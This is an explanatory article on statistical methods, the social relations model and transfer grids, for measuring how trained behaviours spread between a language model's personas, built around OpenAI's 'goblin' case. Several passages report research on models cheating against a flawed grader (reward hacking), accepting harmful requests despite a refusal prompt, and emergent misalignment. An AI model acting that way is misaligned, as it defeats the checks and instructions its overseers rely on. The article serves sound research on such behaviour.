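# Separating source, recipient and pairwise effects when trained behaviours spread between personas

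## What does it mean for a trained behaviour to spread between personas?

A large language model can answer in many characters, and developers sometimes train it further while it plays one of them. The behaviour it learns there often appears when it plays the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in ChatGPT in which a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures began in training for one optional personality, "Nerdy", and then appeared well outside it.

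OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and the creature words clustered among users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

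The cause was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and later answers shift towards the rewarded kind. OpenAI used a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style and applied it only under the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. Yet during training, mentions of these words rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

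Anyone who wants to score spread first has to choose whether to measure absolute or relative change. If a habit is eighty times rarer outside the Nerdy persona than within it, and both rates double, it stays eighty times rarer. The spread would look slight in percentage points, because the increase outside Nerdy is one-eightieth of the increase within it, but complete as a ratio, because both rates grew by the same factor.

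Creature words could also pass from one model to the next when developers reuse a model's outputs as examples in later training. OpenAI found many such examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy persona but still showed a further increase in creature words. Reused outputs can have this effect whatever personas are involved. Spread between personas is a narrower effect, in which training a model under one persona changes what the same model does under another.

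### One model, many personas

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* how a language model comes to have characters. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads well, it has to simulate the people in them. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning means any further training of an already trained model. It includes post-training and also much smaller jobs, such as training on a few thousand examples of one habit. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output.

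A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's first message, and it changes none of those numbers. The one for Nerdy began by describing "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Training under a persona means putting the same system prompt before every training example. But the model uses the same parameters with every prompt, so nothing in ordinary fine-tuning guarantees that a behaviour learned under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

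"Persona" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a consistent pattern of behaviour that a few words can describe, such as "unsafe", and studies how fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes a model give unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs. In that paper, training instils the persona. For the goblin case, it helps to separate the persona, which a system prompt usually sets (Nerdy), from the behaviour, which is whatever the model learns while that prompt is in place (mentioning goblins).

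Without any such prompt, a model still has a character, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the default persona in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. This is the helpful assistant that a model adopts when it has no explicit instructions on how to behave. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used system prompts to elicit 275 other roles, from gamer to oracle, from three models, and concluded that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its default. It probably matters little whether "default" means no prompt or a bland one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B's preferences among 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 between a run with no prompt and a run with "You are a helpful assistant." The spread of a trained behaviour could be more sensitive to this difference than preferences are.

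Behaviours also spread from the default persona to others. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and its acceptance rate rose from 0% to 100%. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model had accepted none under the same prompt.

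### What one trained persona leaves open

In the simplest version of the goblin finding, a model learns to mention goblins under the Nerdy persona and then mentions them under the default persona too. This could be because Nerdy is a strong source, and a behaviour trained under it spreads widely. Or the default may be a ready recipient, which would have picked up goblins from training under any persona. It's also possible that Nerdy is an ordinary source and the default an ordinary recipient, but that behaviours spread easily between these two in particular, perhaps because both are helpful AIs. Finally, mentioning goblins may spread easily between all personas, in which case this pair is typical.

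Psychologists have the same problem when they study people. *A Practical Tool for Family Assessment Based on the Social Relations Model* begins with a therapist whose youngest client reports a very anxious relationship with the father. A single high score like this is consistent with four explanations: the child may be anxious with the whole family, the whole family may be anxious with the father, the anxiety may be specific to this relationship, or anxiety may be high in all the family's relationships.

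The social relations model is psychology's method for separating source, recipient and pairwise effects. David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed it in the late 1970s, and researchers have since applied it to dogs, mice and countries as well as people. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, explain that to understand why Debby finds Alan intelligent, a researcher must know how intelligent Debby finds other people and how intelligent other people find Alan.

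Testing the Nerdy-trained model under twenty personas would show where goblins appear most often, but it would not distinguish a persona that takes up every behaviour from one that takes up only what Nerdy training instils. Similarly, training under twenty personas and testing only the default would not distinguish a strong source from a persona that has a special link to the default.

### The transfer grid

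A researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of one starting model under each persona, using the same examples, and then tests every copy under every persona. The scores form a square table, called the transfer grid, with a row for each persona trained on and a column for each persona tested. Zhao and colleagues built such grids for goblin mentions and three other behaviours. No copy trains on another copy's output, so reused outputs cannot explain the scores.

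The cells on the diagonal, where the trained and tested personas are the same, need separate treatment because they measure whether the model learned the behaviour rather than whether it spread. Back and Kenny's standard design, the round robin, has everyone rate everyone else and leaves the diagonal blank. For personas the diagonal is still worth recording, because a row can be low just because the model barely learned the behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues found that choices such as a lower learning rate or shorter training reduced transfer mainly by weakening what the model learned.

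The numbers in this grid are invented. Each cell shows the rise, in percentage points, in the share of answers that mention goblins. The third persona, Professional, is another ChatGPT personality that OpenAI describes as polished and precise.

| Trained under | Tested under Nerdy | Tested under Default | Tested under Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | (70) | 35 | 25 |
| Default | 20 | (70) | 15 |
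| Professional | 10 | 15 | (70) |

Each of the six off-diagonal cells equals their average, 20, adjusted for the training persona and the test persona. Training under Nerdy adds 10, and training under Professional subtracts 10. Testing under Default adds 5, and testing under Professional subtracts 5.

Nerdy's source effect is 10 points, which means that behaviours the model learns under Nerdy spread to other personas 10 points more than average. Default's recipient effect is 5 points, which means that behaviours the model learns under other personas spread to Default 5 points more than average. Psychologists call these actor and partner effects. Nerdy to Default has the highest value off the diagonal, but there is no pairwise effect, because the average of 20 plus the source and recipient effects is exactly 35.

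Now suppose that cell held 50. Nerdy's general strength as a source and Default's general readiness as a recipient don't explain the extra 15 points. Those points are a pairwise effect, which psychologists call a relationship effect. The effect can differ by direction, so spread from Default to Nerdy could be unremarkable, just as Sandy may trust Mark more than Mark trusts Sandy (Kenny, 1998, *Social Relations Modeling Information*). *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a likely example. After training on stories, an AI assistant behaved like whichever character was more assistant-like, and the result carried over to other personas set by system prompts. This is likely a pairwise effect because resemblance depends on both members of a pair.

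A real researcher has only the cells and must estimate the effects from them. Averaging each row misstates the gaps between sources because the diagonal is missing. In the original grid, the row averages are 30 for Nerdy, 17.5 for Default and 12.5 for Professional, so Nerdy appears to lead Default by 12.5 points and Default to lead Professional by 5, although both gaps are 10 in the recipe. Default is the recipient that picks up the behaviour most readily, and its own row is the only one without a test under Default, so that row's average is too low.

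The social relations model has formulas that correct for this, but they cannot isolate a special pair when there are only three personas. In the grid containing the 50, they assign 2.5 of the 15 extra points to the overall average, 5 to Nerdy as a source and 5 to Default as a recipient. That leaves 2.5 for the pair, and each of the other five cells also has a remainder of 2.5, positive or negative. According to Kenny, estimating the model requires at least four members, so a three-by-three grid can only illustrate the effects. Kenny also warns that separating a true pairwise effect from measurement error requires repeated measurements.

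### Why the split matters

If Nerdy is a strong source, the fix is to change training under Nerdy. OpenAI did this when it removed the reward that favoured goblins, filtered creature words out of training data and retired the personality. If some other persona is a susceptible recipient, cleaning up one source will not protect it for long, because it can pick up the next habit from another source. That persona needs regular tests or its own safeguard. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, got such a safeguard. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that Codex's system prompt for GPT-5.5 included two instructions not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant to the request. If the behaviour spreads only between one particular pair of personas, a targeted check of that pair may be enough.

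OpenAI's evidence could not have shown which of these was the right remedy for the goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI used an instruction in the prompt as a quick remedy.

### Some statistical vocabulary

Often the interest lies less in Nerdy itself than in how much personas differ as sources at all. Variance measures this: it is the average squared distance from the mean. In the toy grid the source effects are 10, 0 and −10, with a variance of about 67, while the recipient effects are 0, 5 and −5, with a variance of about 17. So it matters more which persona the model trains under than which one it faces in the test. (Estimates for a wider population of personas need some corrections to these simple averages.)

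Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, by averaging the product of their distances from their means. It is positive in the toy grid because Professional is both the weakest source and the least ready recipient. Kenny distinguishes two cases among people. John may like others in general and be generally liked, or he and James may especially like each other. The first corresponds to source–recipient covariance, which measures whether personas that spread behaviours widely also take them up readily. The second corresponds to mutual transfer, which concerns whether an unusually strong link from one persona to another tends to run in both directions.

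A random effect is one that the analyst treats as a draw from a larger population. In *Mathematics of the SRM*, Kenny treats actors and partners this way, so the aim is to estimate the variance across the population, and any one person's effect is not of primary interest. If personas are treated this way, the ones in the grid are a sample of the many a developer could have written.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty left by a sample as a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis, usually that an effect is absent, were true. For example, a p-value of 0.01 for differences between sources would mean that, if all personas were equally strong sources, differences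 at least this large would arise in about one study in a hundred. It would not mean there is a 1% chance that they are equally strong.

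## How are source, recipient and pairwise effects calculated?

The social relations model treats each off-diagonal cell of a transfer grid as a sum of four parts:

cell(i, j) = mean + source(i) + recipient(j) + pairwise(i, j)

Here i is the persona the model trains under, and j is the persona it adopts in the test. The mean is the average of all off-diagonal cells. In the toy grid, the Nerdy-to-Default cell was 20 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 35.

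Three variances and two covariances describe the population that the personas come from. The source, recipient and pairwise effects each have a variance. The two covariances are the source–recipient covariance and the pairwise covariance, which is between the pairwise effect from persona A to persona B and the one from B to A. Dividing the pairwise covariance by the pairwise variance gives mutual transfer.

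An ordinary two-way analysis of variance, the standard way to split a table into row and column effects, includes the three variances but neither covariance. It treats the row and column labels as unrelated, but in a transfer grid they are the same personas. Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, shows what this can miss, using data on exports among 30 countries in 1990. Countries that exported more than average also imported more than average, and an unusually large flow in one direction usually came with an unusually large flow back.

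Each of the five quantities affects how cells of the grid vary together. Hoff derives the covariances, which look like this for personas:

| Two cells | Example | Expected covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained persona | Nerdy to Default, Nerdy to Professional | Source variance |
| Same tested persona | Nerdy to Default, Professional to Default | Recipient variance |
| Tested persona of one is trained persona of the other | Nerdy to Default, Default to Professional | Source–recipient covariance |
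| Same pair, opposite directions | Nerdy to Default, Default to Nerdy | Pairwise covariance plus twice the source–recipient covariance |
| No persona in common | Nerdy to Default, Professional to a fourth persona | Zero |

The variance of a single cell is the sum of the source, recipient and pairwise variances (Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch, 2020, *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*). Hoff adds twice the source–recipient covariance to this sum. This looks like a mistake, because that covariance links two effects of the same persona, while an off-diagonal cell combines the source effect of one persona with the recipient effect of another.

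The model has no term for clusters. If a group of villainous personas pass habits freely among themselves, the model will estimate several high pairwise effects without connecting them. Hoff tested for this kind of pattern in the trade data with a statistic that multiplies the leftover flows around each triangle of countries. The model could not reproduce the observed value, even after allowing for national income, distance and political system. Hoff's remedy gives each country a position on a few hidden traits and adds a term for how well the exporter's traits match the importer's. A grid with obvious families of personas may need something similar.

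### Where the model comes from

*Statistical analyses for round robin interaction data* (Gill and Swartz, 2001) traces the first formal model for such grids to Lev and Kinder in 1957. The more general version used today comes from Warner, Kenny and Stoto (1979), who applied it to how long people spoke in conversation. Warner (1980) published a BASIC program that ran the calculation on a microprocessor in *Round robin analysis of variance*. Kenny and La Voie (1984) presented the social relations model as a general framework for studying people in pairs.

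Geneticists separately developed much the same model for experiments that cross every breeding line with every other, using each line as both mother and father and leaving out self-crosses. SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* works through an example with eight lines of Aztec tobacco. Li and Loken (2002) brought the two traditions under one theory in *A Unified Theory of Statistical Analysis and Inference for Variance Component Models*.

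### Why plain averages mislead

Row averages misled in the toy grid because, with the diagonal left out, each persona is missing from its own comparison set. The size of the error follows from one fact. The recipient effects in a grid sum to zero, so the effects of all the personas other than i must add up to minus the recipient effect of i. The same holds for source effects. In a grid of n personas, this gives two equations for each persona:

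row average(i) − mean = source(i) − recipient(i) / (n − 1)

column average(i) − mean = recipient(i) − source(i) / (n − 1)

(Pairwise effects drop out, because the estimated ones average zero along every row and column.) Call the left-hand sides the row gap and the column gap. Solving the equations gives the corrected formulas:

source(i) = (n − 1) / [n(n − 2)] × [(n − 1) × row gap(i) + column gap(i)]

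recipient(i) = (n − 1) / [n(n − 2)] × [(n − 1) × column gap(i) + row gap(i)]

*Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components* (Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues, 2018) and *ARRMA*, a paper on how people judge what others think of them, give the same formulas in a slightly longer form. In the toy grid, the formulas recover source effects of exactly 10, 0 and −10, whereas the raw row averages put Default much too close to Professional. The error in a row gap shrinks as the grid grows, from half of the persona's own recipient effect with three personas to one-nineteenth of it with twenty.

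A row average that includes the diagonal is a valid estimate only if the diagonal cells follow the same additive rule as the rest. Loncke and colleagues note that this average could be used if family members also rated themselves, but in a persona grid the diagonal cells measure how well the model learned the behaviour in the first place. With the toy grid's diagonal of 70s included, the gaps between successive sources are 8.3 and 3.3 points, when both should be 10.

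Plain averages are fine if a researcher trains under one set of personas and tests under an entirely different set. No row then has an empty cell where a persona would be paired with itself, and *ARRMA* gives the source effect as the row average minus the mean. But because no persona appears in both roles, the researcher cannot tell whether good sources are also ready recipients, as Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019) point out for people in *Tutorial*. Nor can the researcher detect mutual transfer, since no pair appears in both directions.

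### A six-by-six example

No one appears to have published this calculation for a persona grid, so this section adapts a textbook example from Kenny, which uses hypothetical scores that six people gave each other. Here, A to F are six personas, and each number is the strength of a trained behaviour on some scale. Kenny gives the source effects, their variance and the correction to that variance. The other figures follow from the same data and formulas.

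| Trained under | A | B | C | D | E | F | Row average | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.208 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | −1.625 |
| C | 5 | 4 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.0 | −0.167 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | −0.208 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | – | 3 | 3.0 | −1.083 |
| F | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 9 | – | 5.8 | 1.875 |
| Column average | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 | |
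| Recipient effect | −0.458 | 0.375 | −0.333 | −0.542 | 0.083 | 0.875 | | |

The 30 cells sum to 123, so the mean is 4.1. With six personas, the multiplier (n − 1) / [n(n − 2)] is 5/24. Persona A has a row gap of 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3 and a column gap of 3.4 − 4.1 = −0.7. Its source effect is 5/24 × (5 × 1.3 − 0.7) = 1.208, and its recipient effect is 5/24 × (5 × −0.7 + 1.3) = −0.458.

The correction matters even in a grid this small and tidy. After correction, F is a readier recipient than B (0.875 against 0.375), although its column average is lower (4.6 against 4.8). F's average is lower because F is the strongest source, and its own column is the only one that excludes it as a source. Similarly, C and D have the same row average, but D is a slightly weaker source after correction, because D is the poorest recipient and its row is the only one that doesn't include a test under D.

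Subtracting the mean, the source effect and the recipient effect from each cell leaves the pairwise effects:

| Trained under | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1.68 | 0.03 | 1.23 | 1.61 | −1.18 |
| B | −0.02 | – | −1.14 | 1.07 | −0.56 | 0.65 |
| C | 1.53 | −0.31 | – | −0.39 | −2.02 | 1.19 |
| D | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.44 | – | −1.98 | 0.23 |
| E | −1.56 | 0.61 | 1.32 | 0.53 | – | −0.89 |
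| F | −0.52 | 0.65 | −0.64 | −2.43 | 2.94 | – |

The largest pairwise effect is from F to E. The value in that cell is 9, while F's source effect and E's recipient effect predict only 6.06.

### From effects to variances

The variance calculation starts with the pairs, because the other estimates depend on them. Each of the 15 pairs has two pairwise effects, one in each direction, and the calculation uses their sum and their difference. If links tend to be mutual, the two effects will be similar, so the sums will vary much more than the differences. If links tend to run one way, the differences will vary much more than the sums.

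Squaring the 15 sums, adding them up and halving gives 15.2. Doing the same with the differences gives 30.667. The next step is to divide by the number of independent pieces of information in each, which is less than 15 because the fitted effects force every row and column to average zero. The sums keep n(n − 3)/2 = 9 and the differences (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 = 10. The results are:

pairwise variance + pairwise covariance = 15.2 / 9 = 1.689

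pairwise variance − pairwise covariance = 30.667 / 10 = 3.067

So the pairwise variance is 2.378 and the pairwise covariance is −0.689. The model needs at least four personas because n(n − 3)/2 equals zero when n is three. With three personas, the two pairwise effects in every pair cancel exactly, as they did in the toy grid with the 50, leaving no information about whether links are mutual.

The six estimated source effects have a variance of 1.772 (dividing by five rather than six, as is usual for a sample), but this overstates the true source variance because each estimate is based on only a few cells, each with its own pairwise effect. Even if all personas were equally strong sources, their estimated effects would differ because some would have larger pairwise effects by chance.

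Kenny demonstrates the problem by analysing the same data as if they came from smaller groups. With groups of five the variance of the estimates rises to 1.894, and with groups of four to 2.112, although nothing about the people has changed. The solution is to work out how much spread the pairwise effects would produce by themselves, and subtract it:

correction = [(n − 1) × pairwise variance + pairwise covariance] / [n(n − 2)]

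The correction here is (5 × 2.378 − 0.689) / 24 = 0.467, and subtracting it leaves a source variance of 1.306. The groups of four and five have larger corrections, which also bring their source variances down to 1.306. Kenny describes the result as a forecast of the variance with an infinite number of partners. With twenty personas and the same pairwise effects, the correction would be only about 0.12.

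The same correction applies to recipients. For the source–recipient covariance, the pairwise variance and covariance swap places in the formula, and the correction is −0.044.

| Quantity | Before correction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source variance | 1.772 | 0.467 | 1.306 |
| Recipient variance | 0.306 | 0.467 | −0.161 |
| Source–recipient covariance | 0.111 | −0.044 | 0.156 |
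| Pairwise variance | | | 2.378 |
| Pairwise covariance | | | −0.689 |

(Some final digits differ by one because the calculation carries more decimals than the table shows.)

Mutual transfer is −0.689 / 2.378, or about −0.29. If these were personas, an unusually strong link in one direction would tend to come with a weak link in the other direction, as with F and E, whose pairwise effects are 2.94 and −0.89. With only 15 pairs, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

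### When a variance comes out negative

The estimated recipient variance is −0.161. A true variance cannot be negative, but this estimate can, because it is the observed spread among the recipient effects minus the spread expected from pairwise effects alone. If all the personas were equally ready recipients, pairwise effects should still produce a spread of about 0.467, and the observed spread is only 0.306. According to Kenny, negative estimates arise when the true variance is very near zero. If it is exactly zero, the estimate should be negative roughly half the time.

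By convention, researchers treat a negative variance as zero. The source, recipient and pairwise variances are then 1.306, 0 and 2.378, a total of 3.683. Sources account for about 35% of the total, recipients for 0% and pairs for 65%. The pairs' share includes measurement noise, because each cell has only one score.

Setting a negative estimate to zero is harmless for a single grid, but it biases averages over many grids. The uncorrected estimates are right on average, with errors in both directions. Replacing the negative ones with zero raises some estimates and lowers none, so the average comes out too high. A paper on a transfer grid should therefore report the uncorrected −0.161 as well as the zero.

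Setting the variance to zero also leaves the source–recipient correlation undefined, because the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of two standard deviations, and one of those is now zero. A variance slightly above zero can push the estimate above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. If the recipient variance had been 0.01, the estimate would have been 0.156 / √(1.306 × 0.01), or about 1.36. Kenny suggests computing these correlations only when sources and recipients each explain at least a tenth of the total variance. Estimates of the correlation between the two roles can be biased in larger samples too. *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks with individual-level data* (2026) reports a downward bias in correlations of this kind between households, and attributes it to having only 32 households.

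A negative variance should also change how one reads the individual effects. F's recipient effect of 0.875 is the highest of the six, but there is little reason to think F is more susceptible than the others, because the six effects vary less than one would expect from pairings alone. The R Project's manual for TripleR, a program that fits the model, advises against interpreting the effects at all in this case. A developer who gave F its own safeguard because of this grid would probably be responding to chance.

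Other data can show the reverse pattern. Koster and colleagues analyse who asks whom for advice among the employees of a high-tech firm. Employees varied much more in how many colleagues came to them for advice (a variance of 1.03) than in how many they went to (0.33). Pairwise effects accounted for about 43% of the total variance, and the pairwise correlation was 0.73, so asking for advice tended to be mutual. This pattern in a persona grid would be a reason to focus on recipients, but it would be hard to see before the effects were separated.

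### Other ways to estimate the variances

The calculation above uses the method of moments, which sets sums of squares from the data equal to their expected values under the model and solves for the unknown variances. It can be done by hand and doesn't assume any particular shape for the distributions. For a complete grid, it is unbiased. Its main practical weakness is missing data. Loncke and colleagues note that the formulas for the effects fail if one cell is missing, so a single failed test run means filling the gap or using a more general method. Gill and Swartz extend the variance calculation to uneven designs.

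Maximum likelihood instead finds the variances and covariances that make the observed grid most probable, usually assuming that all the effects are normally distributed. Wong (1981), in *Round Robin Analysis of Variance Via Maximum Likelihood*, gave the first algorithm for round-robin data. The method has long been in use, although Kenny's outdated page describes it as too demanding. Nestler and colleagues developed a version that handles several measures at once. One reason they give for preferring likelihood or Bayesian methods to moments is that the moment estimator cannot include other variables that might explain the effects, such as how villainous a persona is.

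When a variance is near zero, maximum likelihood and the method of moments can give different estimates. A common variant, restricted maximum likelihood, accounts for the mean also being estimated from the data. For a complete grid, it gives the same estimates as the method of moments whenever those estimates are possible values. For Kenny's matrix they are not, so restricted maximum likelihood gives the best estimates within the allowed limits, which are a recipient variance of about 0.01 and a source–recipient correlation of exactly 1. The correlation is 1 only because the estimate has reached a limit, so it is no more meaningful than the undefined correlation and doesn't show that the best sources are always the best recipients. Programs that don't enforce the limits can instead return impossible values, which Loncke and colleagues list as a common problem in small samples.

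Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, a distribution describing which variances seem plausible before seeing the data, and updates it using the grid. This produces a distribution of plausible values, usually summarised by its average. The method can handle missing cells without special difficulty, and Gill and Swartz (2005), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dyadic Data*, argue that it suits studies with few subjects because it doesn't rely on large-sample approximations. The usual priors allow only positive variances, so the average is always above zero. Even if personas don't differ at all as recipients, a Bayesian analysis of a small grid will still give a positive estimate of how much they differ.

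Gill and Swartz's 2001 paper compares all three methods on Warner's conversation data. Each of eight people talked privately with every other person on three occasions, for 12 to 15 minutes each time, and the score was the percentage of time each person spent speaking. A source effect here is talkativeness, and a recipient effect is the ability to get others to talk. The repeated conversations let the model separate pairwise effects from noise, so the pairwise figures in this table exclude noise. The two Bayesian columns use priors with different expected variances, 70 and 40.

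| Quantity | Moments | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian (prior 70) | Bayesian (prior 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source variance | 92.0 | 84.2 | 129.4 | 116.2 |
| Recipient variance | 40.9 | 40.7 | 76.2 | 62.3 |
| Source–recipient covariance | −40.4 | −41.6 | −42.3 | −42.4 |
| Pairwise variance | 30.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
| Pairwise covariance | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

Moments and maximum likelihood nearly agree, except on the source variance. The Bayesian estimates of source and recipient variance are much higher, and they move when the prior does. Gill and Swartz aren't surprised by this. Eight people provide only seven independent pieces of information about how much people differ in talkativeness, which is too little to outweigh the prior. There are many more pairs than people, so the pairwise variance depends less on the method. A persona grid would have the same weakness, and it would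 affect the two variances that matter most for deciding whether to fix sources or protect recipients. (All of these estimates are also very uncertain, whatever the method.)

The prior can be based on the largest plausible effect. For the conversations, Gill and Swartz reasoned that talkativeness could hardly shift anyone's share by more than 25 percentage points from an average of 50. Taking 25 as three standard deviations gives a variance of (25/3)², or about 70. A researcher with a persona grid could set the prior for source effects in the same way. In their 2005 paper, Gill and Swartz recommend running the analysis with a range of values to see how much the answer changes, which seems essential with a dozen personas or fewer.

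The effects of individual people were much more stable than the variances. The most talkative person had an estimated effect of 13.8 when Gill and Swartz used the maximum likelihood variances, and 13.3 and 13.0 with the two priors. All three estimates include some shrinkage, which means they are pulled towards zero to the extent that noise or lucky pairings could have produced them. The corrected formulas for Kenny's matrix do not include shrinkage. Roughly three-quarters (1.306 / 1.772) of the variance among the six source effects is real, so a fair guess at F's source effect is nearer 1.4 than 1.875. By the same reasoning, the recipient effects shrink to zero.

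For a complete grid with one score per cell, the method of moments seems the best starting point. It is unbiased, anyone can check it by hand, and a negative variance estimate shows that the data contain no sign of a difference. Likelihood and Bayesian methods are more useful when cells are missing or when the researcher wants to explain the effects as well as measure them.

### Software

Several free packages for the statistical language R fit the model. TripleR uses the method of moments and can analyse a single group, such as a transfer grid. It can also leave individual source or recipient effects out of its output when their share of the variance falls below a threshold the user sets. R-universe's *TripleR* page lists version 1.5.5. Nestler and colleagues' srm package uses maximum likelihood. Knight's *roundRobinR*, now at version 2.0.0, fits the model as a multilevel regression, reports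 both correlations and accepts explanatory variables.

For Bayesian estimation, Koster and colleagues provide step-by-step templates for Stat-JR, a program that runs only on Windows. Some are for yes-or-no outcomes or counts, and these may suit a rare behaviour, such as mentioning goblins, better than a model that assumes normal distributions. Gill and Swartz's 2005 paper uses WinBUGS, an older general-purpose program.

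The software packages use terms from psychology, in which the trained persona is the actor (or perceiver) and the tested persona is the partner (or target). Most take data with one row per combination of trained and tested persona, rather than a square table, and separate columns for the trained persona, the tested persona and the score. The calculation should exclude the diagonal scores, where the trained and tested personas are the same.

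## What has to be repeated to tell real effects from noise?

Scores in a transfer grid are noisy, but the formulas for source, recipient and pairwise effects treat them as exact. Much of the noise affects several cells at once. One training run that happens to turn out well can raise a whole row, and one inaccurate baseline can shift a whole column. Averaging along the row or column doesn't remove an error that every cell shares, so noise can look like a strong source or a susceptible recipient.

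### One training run fills a row

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with the same persona and the same data produce different models. In a transfer grid, one run usually supplies every score in a row. If the copy trained under Nerdy happens to learn the goblin habit unusually well, goblins become more common across the whole row, and Nerdy looks like a strong source.

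Suppose the true source effects have a variance of 0.10 across personas, and runs under the same persona also have a variance of 0.10. With one run per persona, the apparent source variance is 0.20, and the researcher can't tell from the grid that half of it is due to chance. The correction for pairwise effects doesn't fix this, because it removes only the spread that pairings produce. If the researcher trains three copies per persona and averages their rows, the apparent variance falls to 0.10 + 0.10/3, or 0.133. The spread among copies of the same persona also gives an estimate of the run variance, 0.10, and subtracting a third of that from 0.133 leaves the true 0.10.

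Run noise also weakens the measured correlation between source and recipient effects. It inflates the source variance, which is in the denominator of the correlation. On average it doesn't change the source–recipient covariance, because luck in training under Nerdy doesn't affect how readily Nerdy takes up habits from elsewhere. With one run per persona, a true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to about 0.42 in this example.

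How much runs differ probably depends on the kind of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They repeated the training with several random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices), and only 2 of 12 open models showed the effect consistently. Some of the other ten may never have shown it, so this is only rough evidence about noise.

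Zhao and colleagues report large differences between reinforcement learning runs. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader and measured how often it cheated. When the training prompt favoured cheating, the model cheated in 23.3% of its answers under the default persona, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Runs may differ so much because reinforcement learning cannot reward a trick until the model has stumbled on it. Ordinary fine-tuning is probably steadier because it demonstrates the behaviour from the first example.

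Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models for their persona grids, one for each combination of 15 prompts, four behaviours and two base models. No single grid can therefore separate a persona's effect from the noise of its training run. Comparing the four behaviours partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs. If a persona is a strong source of goblins, flattery and reward hacking, luck is an unlikely explanation, because each result comes from a separate run. The covariance of source effects across behaviours estimates how much personas differ in general. The remaining variation still mixes run noise with real differences that are specific to one behaviour.

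Error bars often leave out the variation between training runs. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs on unrelated subjects. In one comparison, the error bars are binomial standard errors from a single seed. Such bars show how much a rate might change if the same model answered a new batch of questions. For a rate of 50% and 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.6 points, no matter how much the rate would have differed in a second training run.

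Changing the seed doesn't change the training examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. If a grid uses the same examples for every persona, a quirk in them that affects all personas equally only shifts the mean. But if the wording happens to suit Nerdy, Nerdy will have a high source effect in every rerun. Some repeats should therefore use new examples as well as a new seed.

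### Baselines, prompts and judges act on columns

Transfer scores are usually changes from a baseline, so the researcher measures the untrained model once under each persona and subtracts the result from every score in that persona's column. If the baseline for Professional is 3 points too low by chance, every score in its column is 3 points too high, and Professional looks more susceptible than it is.

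The baseline matters as much as the rest of the column combined, but it may be based on only as many answers as a single cell. With 20 personas and 200 answers per cell, 19 cells supply 3,800 answers to the column average, compared with 200 for the baseline. If the behaviour's rate is 20% throughout, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for the column average and 2.8 for the baseline. Collecting about as many baseline answers as the whole column contains would fix this and require no extra training.

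When the score is a plain difference, baseline error affects only the recipient effects and the overall mean. With other scores, it can also create false pairwise effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on each of 49 values and tested them on 66. They divide a rise by the distance from the baseline to the top of the scale, and a fall by the distance to the bottom. If training raises a model's alignment with some value from 0.90 to 0.95, the score is 0.5, because half the gap has closed. If the measured baseline were 0.88, the score would be 0.58, and if it were 0.92, it would be 0.38. A baseline error of 0.02 changes the scores in the column by different amounts, and those differences can look like pairwise effects.

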